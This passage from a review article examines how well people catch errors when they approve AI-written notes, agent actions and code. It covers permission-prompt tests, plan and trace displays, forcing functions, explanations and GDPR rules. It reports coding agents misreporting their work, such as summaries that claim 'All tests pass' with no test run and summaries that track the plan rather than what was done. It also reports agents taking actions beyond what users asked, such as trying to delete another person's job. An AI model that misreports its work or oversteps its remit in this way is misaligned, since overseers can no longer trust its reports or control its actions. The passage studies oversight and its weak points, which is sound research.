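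The specialists did not appear to copy the chatbot. A computer did no better than chance at identifying, from a specialist's own notes, whether the patient had used the chatbot. The researchers also found no clear difference between patients who had and those who had not in any of five areas, including diagnosis, tests and treatment.

The specialists had good conditions for independent judgement. They wrote their own notes instead of approving the AI's text, and they could question the patient about anything in the report. But they may still have relied on the report in ways that don't show in the notes. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone, which suggests that specialists took some of the history from the report. Most of them called the reports useful, most often for the suggested diagnoses. If a specialist adopted a wrong diagnosis from a report, a comparison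 of averages across hundreds of notes could easily miss it.

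## Approving the actions and code of AI agents

Doctors who review an AI-written note judge a finished text. People who use an AI agent may also have to approve individual steps while the work is under way, such as a command that a coding agent is about to run on a programmer's computer.

Each approval request shows only a very small part of the agent's work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The AI company Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its incident records, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a computer cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. A permission prompt could show the command to delete that job, but the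 user would have to look elsewhere to find out whose job it was.

### What the reviewer can see

| | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One action, before it happens | The steps around it, and the state of whatever it will affect |
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | What the agent will do if the plan runs into trouble |
| Action trace | The steps the agent took, often with reasons and screenshots | Sources it never opened and options it never considered |
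| Final summary | The results the agent reports | Most of the steps |
| Code change | The lines added and removed | Actions that leave no mark in the code, such as deleting data or reading a password file |

An agent's plan and final summary can differ a good deal from what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared both with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. When agents stated a plan, they never carried out 27.7% of its steps on average. The final summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, so any readable summary would leave most of them out. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more the steps in its summary resembled the plan rather than the log.

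One summary included the claim "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run. A developer who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The overall figures are approximate because a language model extracted the plans and matched many of the summaries' claims to actions.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

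The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain such a drop, as would the low vigilance that sets in when errors are rare. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who approved quickly from the start.

Missing context probably doesn't explain most of these failures, since the danger was in the text of the prompt. However, the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, and some may have assumed it held nothing worth protecting. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected safe commands, so the figures don't measure how well they told dangerous commands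 from safe ones.

The company also had a product change to justify, because it was replacing permission prompts for most individual and team customers with auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testing with clearly dangerous commands favours the automated check. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%, mostly because it misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic wrote then that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and its August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. These points weaken the comparison between people and software more than they weaken the finding that people missed most of the commands.

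The testers would also have added little to the automated check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If the testers had behaved the same way alongside the check, together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the check stopped alone.

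Records from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

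Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The approval rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands get through, because most commands are probably safe. It also excludes actions that users had already told the software not to ask about. According to the company, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands.

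The gap between 3% and 39% could mean that people review more carefully when they see a whole plan. A programmer can compare a plan with what they asked for, which is hard to do with a single command. But a programmer may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a simpler design or because reading it gave them a better idea, and rejecting it may be how they ask for a revision.

A plan also contains more to object to. A programmer with a 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans without being any more careful. They would reject 17% of plans with six steps, the typical number in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions. Plan size could therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

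Developers' accounts suggest that plans and approval prompts expose different problems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but not a dangerous command the agent tries later when something fails.

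Other researchers recommend reviewing work in units larger than a single action but smaller than a finished job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the user can judge related actions together. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. However, finishing faster doesn't show that participants caught more errors.

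### Fewer prompts did not help

If people approve too readily because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

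Some participants had to allow or deny every action. Others saw only the actions that an AI model had not already allowed. A third group wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never do it.

| | Decided on every action | AI model screened actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
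| Share of the seven excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share approved when a prompt asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |

When the AI model screened actions, seven of every ten prompts concerned an excessive action, yet participants blocked no more excessive actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. People who wrote rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, perhaps because they felt their rules had already protected them. The reason remains uncertain because the groups differed in several ways besides the number of prompts, and some people in the rule-writing group were not randomly assigned to it.

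The 60% catch rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, perhaps partly because Yan's participants had plain-language descriptions and excessive actions were common. The two studies also measured different things. Of the 34 people who had to allow or deny every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had requested it. Many may have noticed that and welcomed the call. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so the experiment can't rule out fatigue in longer sessions.

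### Code that passes its checks

People can find it hard to judge an agent's code correctly even when they have all the requirements and only six decisions to make. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

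Participants could reread the full requirements, inspect the code and run their own tests. The researchers had warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants readily noticed the visible failures and had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| What the participant did | Cases |
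|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

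Many participants apparently didn't know what to test. The requirements were available, and all but six of the 43 failures involved some extra checking, so neither missing information nor simple inattention explains most of them. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How much participants had used AI agents made no difference.

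Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye tracking didn't reliably indicate success either. Across all participants, gaze settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other.

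The time participants spent on a task was more informative about whether they fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the difference may partly reflect the time needed to make the fix.

A visible failure may briefly make people check better. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so any effect probably fades quickly.

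They did improve from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice could also explain the improvement.

### A clearer record of what the agent did

A better display might help reviewers who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

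In the first study, participants found the standard trace long and tiring to review. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps, such as opening the right website and searching for prices, can still include a mistake.

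For the final study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
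| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages also imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. The two additional correct judgements came from accepting correct answers that others had rejected with the standard display.

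The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its trace, even where the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have reassured people, which could help explain the false confidence. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate rise or fall in the catch rate.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

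Developers who review code closely may still approve an agent's actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was similar among other developers, at 67%. Across all respondents, the share for each type of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

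Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to be less careful when approving their actions. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more quickly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

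Developers who made a habit of inspecting a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve without scrutiny four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check. Approving a command, by contrast, means predicting its effects, often in the middle of other work.

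These are self-reported habits rather than observed errors. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be reasonable. Developers may also be supervising in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary.

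But watching an agent works only if people follow what it is doing. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. Interrupting the agent also doesn't help once it has deleted something that nobody can restore.

### Twice as many code changes

Agents also produce more finished code for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that output should double within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect.

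Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

Meanwhile, human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

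The total number of pull requests also tripled, because the company had more active developers. For every 100 it used to make, it later made about 310. At those review rates, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore giving more attention to code in total, even though a growing amount went unread.

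Reviewers also gave AI-written code some scrutiny. It received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

The flat reversal rate is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If people had been catching many serious faults before their attention dropped, reversals should have risen afterward, unless better code or automated review made up for it. But a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. The rate therefore leaves out faults that developers repair with a new change, as they often do, along with faults nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

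He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all pull requests. The researchers could not tell which code each fix repaired, so they can't determine whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but this is only a loose check for the same reason. Reversals also don't measure harm that an agent causes while writing the code, such as exposing a password.

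Open-source projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 collections of AI-related code and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

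### Unit size, number of prompts and visible failure

None of these studies varied the size of the unit, the number of prompts and the visibility of failure separately, so ranking these three factors means comparing quite different tasks.

The number of prompts probably explains the least about why people approve actions they should block. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. Even if the additional prompts caused that entire increase, most of the misses would have happened anyway. In Yan's experiment, people who saw about ten prompts blocked no more excessive actions than people who saw 18.

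The size of the unit under review matters more clearly when the evidence against an action lies outside the action itself. A reviewer can't tell from a delete command alone that the job being deleted belongs to a colleague. But people still missed many errors when they reviewed larger units. Participants in the programming experiment could see the whole task and missed 61% of the silent defects, and those who reviewed a complete trace of the web agent's work missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. A larger unit is also harder to check thoroughly. Most of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

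The presence or absence of a visible failure best explains which errors people caught. The errors they missed gave no sign of trouble. The dangerous command appeared in an ordinary prompt, the defective code had passed its checks, and the web agent's steps looked reasonable. A failed check gives reviewers a reason to look and a place to start, so it helps both those who were skimming and those who didn't know what to test. This limits what an approval step can add, because the errors that most need a human reviewer are the ones no automated check has flagged.

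## Trials of ways to make review catch more

Linking a draft to its sources or showing related pieces of work together can give reviewers information they lacked. Asking reviewers for their own answer first, planting errors in the work they review, and telling them what they missed mostly affect how much attention they pay or how much they rely on the AI. Explanations and selective review are harder to classify because their value depends partly on what information the AI had.

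### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own should stop it from influencing their first judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight saw the output only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

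Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest figures concern findings on which experts usually agree:

| | AI's output shown with the image | AI's output shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The differences are small and uncertain, but taken at face value, answering first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. A clinic might still prefer answering first if following a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one.

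Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They rated the advice as less useful than the other group did, but took about as long, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), it made little overall difference whether the AI or the doctor gave an opinion first. The 70 doctors averaged 85% on written cases when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The gap between the two orders could be chance, although doctors did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The researchers planted no errors, so these averages can't show which order helps doctors catch more errors.

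Asking the doctor first also caused a problem in that trial, because the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A clinic that wants two independent opinions has to hide each one from the other party.

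For scans, the effect on reading time is uncertain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of software for detecting small growths in the lungs. Consulting the software after an unaided reading added an average of 78 seconds per case, while having it on screen throughout saved 11 seconds, but both estimates are compatible with no change. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European specialist society, notes that several studies found simultaneous use faster but very slightly less accurate.

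A second look can help even if the order matters little. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers of bowel scans first searched for polyps alone and then saw the software's marks. The marks raised the share of affected patients they identified from 57.5% to 64.4%. Specificity fell from 91% to 89%, but that drop could be due to chance.

### Making people stop and think

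Answering first is one example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think before continuing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient.

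Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

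Participants did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, and missing information can't explain this because the ingredient was visible in the photograph. Forcing them to pause recovered a little under half of the lost performance. The three methods did not clearly differ, so a delay may work about as well as requiring a first answer.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so participants must have made slightly poorer use of correct suggestions. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Like the veterinary radiologists, they followed less bad advice partly because they followed less advice overall.

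Getting reviewers to accept the forcing designs is another problem. Participants found these designs more complex, and people tended to handle wrong suggestions better when they liked and trusted the system less. A clinic that chose the review screen its doctors preferred could easily pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on which question reviewers have to answer. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both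 was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

Asking reviewers about assumptions might also lead them to missing context. A doctor who has to say what the ibuprofen reply assumes may realise that it depends on the patient not taking a blood thinner, and then open her medication list. A 30-second delay gives the doctor time to check the list but no particular reason to.

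#### Writing a note before seeing the AI's

Reviewers should notice omissions more easily when they compare a full draft with their own version. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) tested this with first-year medical students at Yale, who wrote notes on an interview and examination of an actor playing a patient. Afterwards, 47 of them received an AI note based on a recording of the same encounter and revised their own notes as they saw fit.

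Trained raters who did not know which notes involved AI found little change in nine of the ten parts they scored. The exception was the statement of the patient's main complaint, where fully acceptable statements fell from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. For full marks, the raters required this statement to say how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so.

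Some students seem to have copied the AI's shorter wording and lost a detail they had already recorded. They had met the patient, so they had the information. More than half of them also agreed that the AI note left out important details, which suggests that reviewers can recognize that a note is incomplete and still miss a particular omission.

The study had no group that started from the AI's note, so it can't show whether writing first prevented other mistakes. Having doctors write first would also remove most of the time savings from AI drafts. In a quicker version, a doctor might write just one line, such as whether the patient needs urgent care, before the draft appears.

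### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation could help a reviewer see that an AI has relied on the wrong evidence. For a mammogram, the explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas most influenced the AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read first without AI, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists.

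| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: radiologist followed the altered recommendation | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| AI shown second: radiologist gave up a correct answer for the altered one | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

Answering first gave far weaker protection here than the veterinary study might suggest. Perhaps changing an answer by one category felt like a small correction, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reverse their judgment that a finding was present or absent. The two rows don't measure the effect of order precisely, because some radiologists in the first row might have chosen the wrong category even without the AI.

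Both kinds of error halved when the radiologists saw heatmaps, but they all saw them in the last session. By then they had read the same images twice and had more experience with the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also differed from clinical use in that half the examinations showed cancer and the AI was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than an AI in a clinic should be.

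The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's recommendations. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, these would still have matched the original recommendations, so a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When an AI makes its own mistake, the same faulty process produces both the recommendation and the heatmap. That may be why explanations did little to protect clinicians from the deliberately biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

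#### Written explanations

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap and can be more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

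| | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | AI's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

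(The ranges separate cases in which the AI's explanation was correct from cases in which it was not.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise mistakes, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column). GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and among cases where it was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no clear advantage. More accurate advice may therefore account for much of the gain.

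The lists seem to have been more dangerous, although the AI erred on different cases in each format. A list of five diagnoses may look complete, so a doctor chooses from it and stops thinking of others. Spitzer and colleagues connect this to the fault-tree research, in which people barely noticed what a diagram left out.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing even when every statement in the explanation is true. Suppose the draft about the bruised knee adds that ibuprofen is suitable because it reduces pain and swelling. A doctor can check that claim, find it correct and become more confident in the reply, even though the claim has no bearing on the warfarin. The AI bases its explanation on the information it used for the answer, so the explanation can't reveal a fact the AI never had.

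People may not check the AI's explanations. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often take the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent, because judging each one takes effort. Their experiment can't confirm this, since every version of their AI gave explanations, but it would explain why participants followed suggestions they could have ruled out by looking at the photograph.

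### Links from a draft to its sources

A link from each statement in a draft to its source passage is more useful to a reviewer than the AI's reasons. For instance, a doctor checking a consultation note could click on "started aspirin" and hear that part of the recording. Such links supply context and make it quicker to find, so they could help both reviewers who had no access to the source and those who would not have searched it.

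A link is most useful for catching invented or distorted statements. It helps much less with omissions, because a missing statement can't have a link. The software could also show which items in the source have no counterpart in the draft, which would make the warfarin entry stand out on the medication list. But a similar method still missed most omissions when Fox and colleagues tried it with AI reviewers.

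Reviewers also have to open the links. Checking 12 linked statements in a reply at five seconds each takes a minute, but the physicians at UC San Diego spent only about five extra seconds reading when they had a draft. A link may also reassure someone who never clicks on it. In the closest test among the agent studies, a display that linked an agent's claims to evidence made people faster and more confident but did not help them find more wrong answers.

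An experiment could test whether reviewers miss errors because they lack the source or because searching it takes too much effort. One group would get the draft alone, a second would also get the full source, and a third would get the draft with links into the source. If the second group caught many more planted errors than the first, the missing source was the main problem. If the third group caught still more, that would suggest the effort of searching had kept reviewers from finding errors.

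### Planted errors in everyday work

Airport baggage screening routinely uses planted errors. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was artificial, if they spotted it, or that they missed it. A clinic could do the same with draft replies to patients, as long as its software stopped every planted error from being sent.

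Planted errors could help reviewers catch more because they make errors less rare, and people search more thoroughly when they expect to find something. They could also help by giving reviewers feedback they seldom get, since a doctor who sends a bad reply may never hear what happened. Planted errors don't supply missing facts about a case, though the feedback can teach a reviewer which source to open next time.

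The number of planted errors probably matters. Cancers were still rare after Evans and colleagues inserted extra ones, and the radiologists missed many of them. The study did not test planting errors as a remedy, but it suggests that adding a few won't solve the problem.

Suppose a clinic's doctors review 1,000 drafts and catch six of the 10 that are faulty. Adding 40 drafts with planted errors would raise the share of faulty drafts from 1% to almost 5% and the number of drafts to review by 4%. If the doctors then caught 70% of the real errors instead of 60%, they would stop one more error. Whether that is worth 40 extra reviews depends on how dangerous the errors are. The doctors might also become more suspicious and reject more sound drafts.

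In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, any benefit from a visible failure seemed to fade after a single task with correct code, so feedback may need to be repeated.

Planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes, because doctors who keep finding misspelled drug names will learn to look for those. An omission that depends on one patient's history is harder to plant, because the software needs a record that contains the missing fact.

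### Larger units and selective review

Showing reviewers related work together lets a doctor, for example, add up the doses in two replies about paracetamol. But the combined work takes longer to check than a single piece, and reducing the number of decisions may not help by itself, as Yan found with permission prompts.

A large task may be easier to review if its intermediate steps stay visible. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people who worked through a decision in several visible steps did better on hard tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. A reviewer can still have the whole task on screen while judging it step by step.

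Selective review saves attention by sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. If those cases contain a share *s* of all the errors, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they see, the overall catch rate is

*s* × *c*

Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the 200 least certain drafts include 24 of them. Doctors who reviewed only those 200 would have more time for each and might catch 80% of the 24, or about 19. If they hurried through all 1,000 and caught 33% of the errors, they would catch only about 13. But reviewing only the 200 leaves the other 16 faulty drafts unchecked, so even perfect reviewers could catch no more than 60% of the errors.

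Those 16 could include many of the errors caused by missing context. If an AI has read only the patient's message, nothing in it would lower the AI's confidence in suggesting ibuprofen for a bruised knee. Selective review can therefore reduce inattention but make missing information more dangerous, unless people also check a random sample of the cases where the AI was confident.

Another way to choose cases for further review is to pick those where two independent judgements disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an evaluation in which using AI as an independent reader cut human readings of mammograms by 41% but raised arbitration by 11%. Cases that the AI and the radiologist get wrong in the same way never reach an arbiter.

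A gentler approach shows people everything but directs their attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other AI models.

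Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure.

The lights may also work less well on an AI's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. Models that receive the same incomplete record may all give the same wrong answer a green light.

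## How to tell a substantive approval from a nominal one

A clinic that tries any of these methods needs to know whether its doctors now catch more errors, and its approval log won't show that. Courts and regulators face the same problem when an organisation says that a person reviewed its automated decisions.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes part in the decision, so a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on the automated decision.

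Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify how much a human reviewer must do. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful and not a "token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These are conditions for catching errors, but the guidelines set no minimum for how many the reviewer has to catch.

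A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A separate decision by the lender was therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. The court did not specify how often a lender must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them.

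Since February 2026, under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK regulator expects reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it. The Act also permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, as long as people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Organisations that no longer need a reviewer to make their decisions lawful therefore have less reason to employ a nominal one.

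The EU may change its own rule, Article 22. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop this change. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

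#### The AI Act

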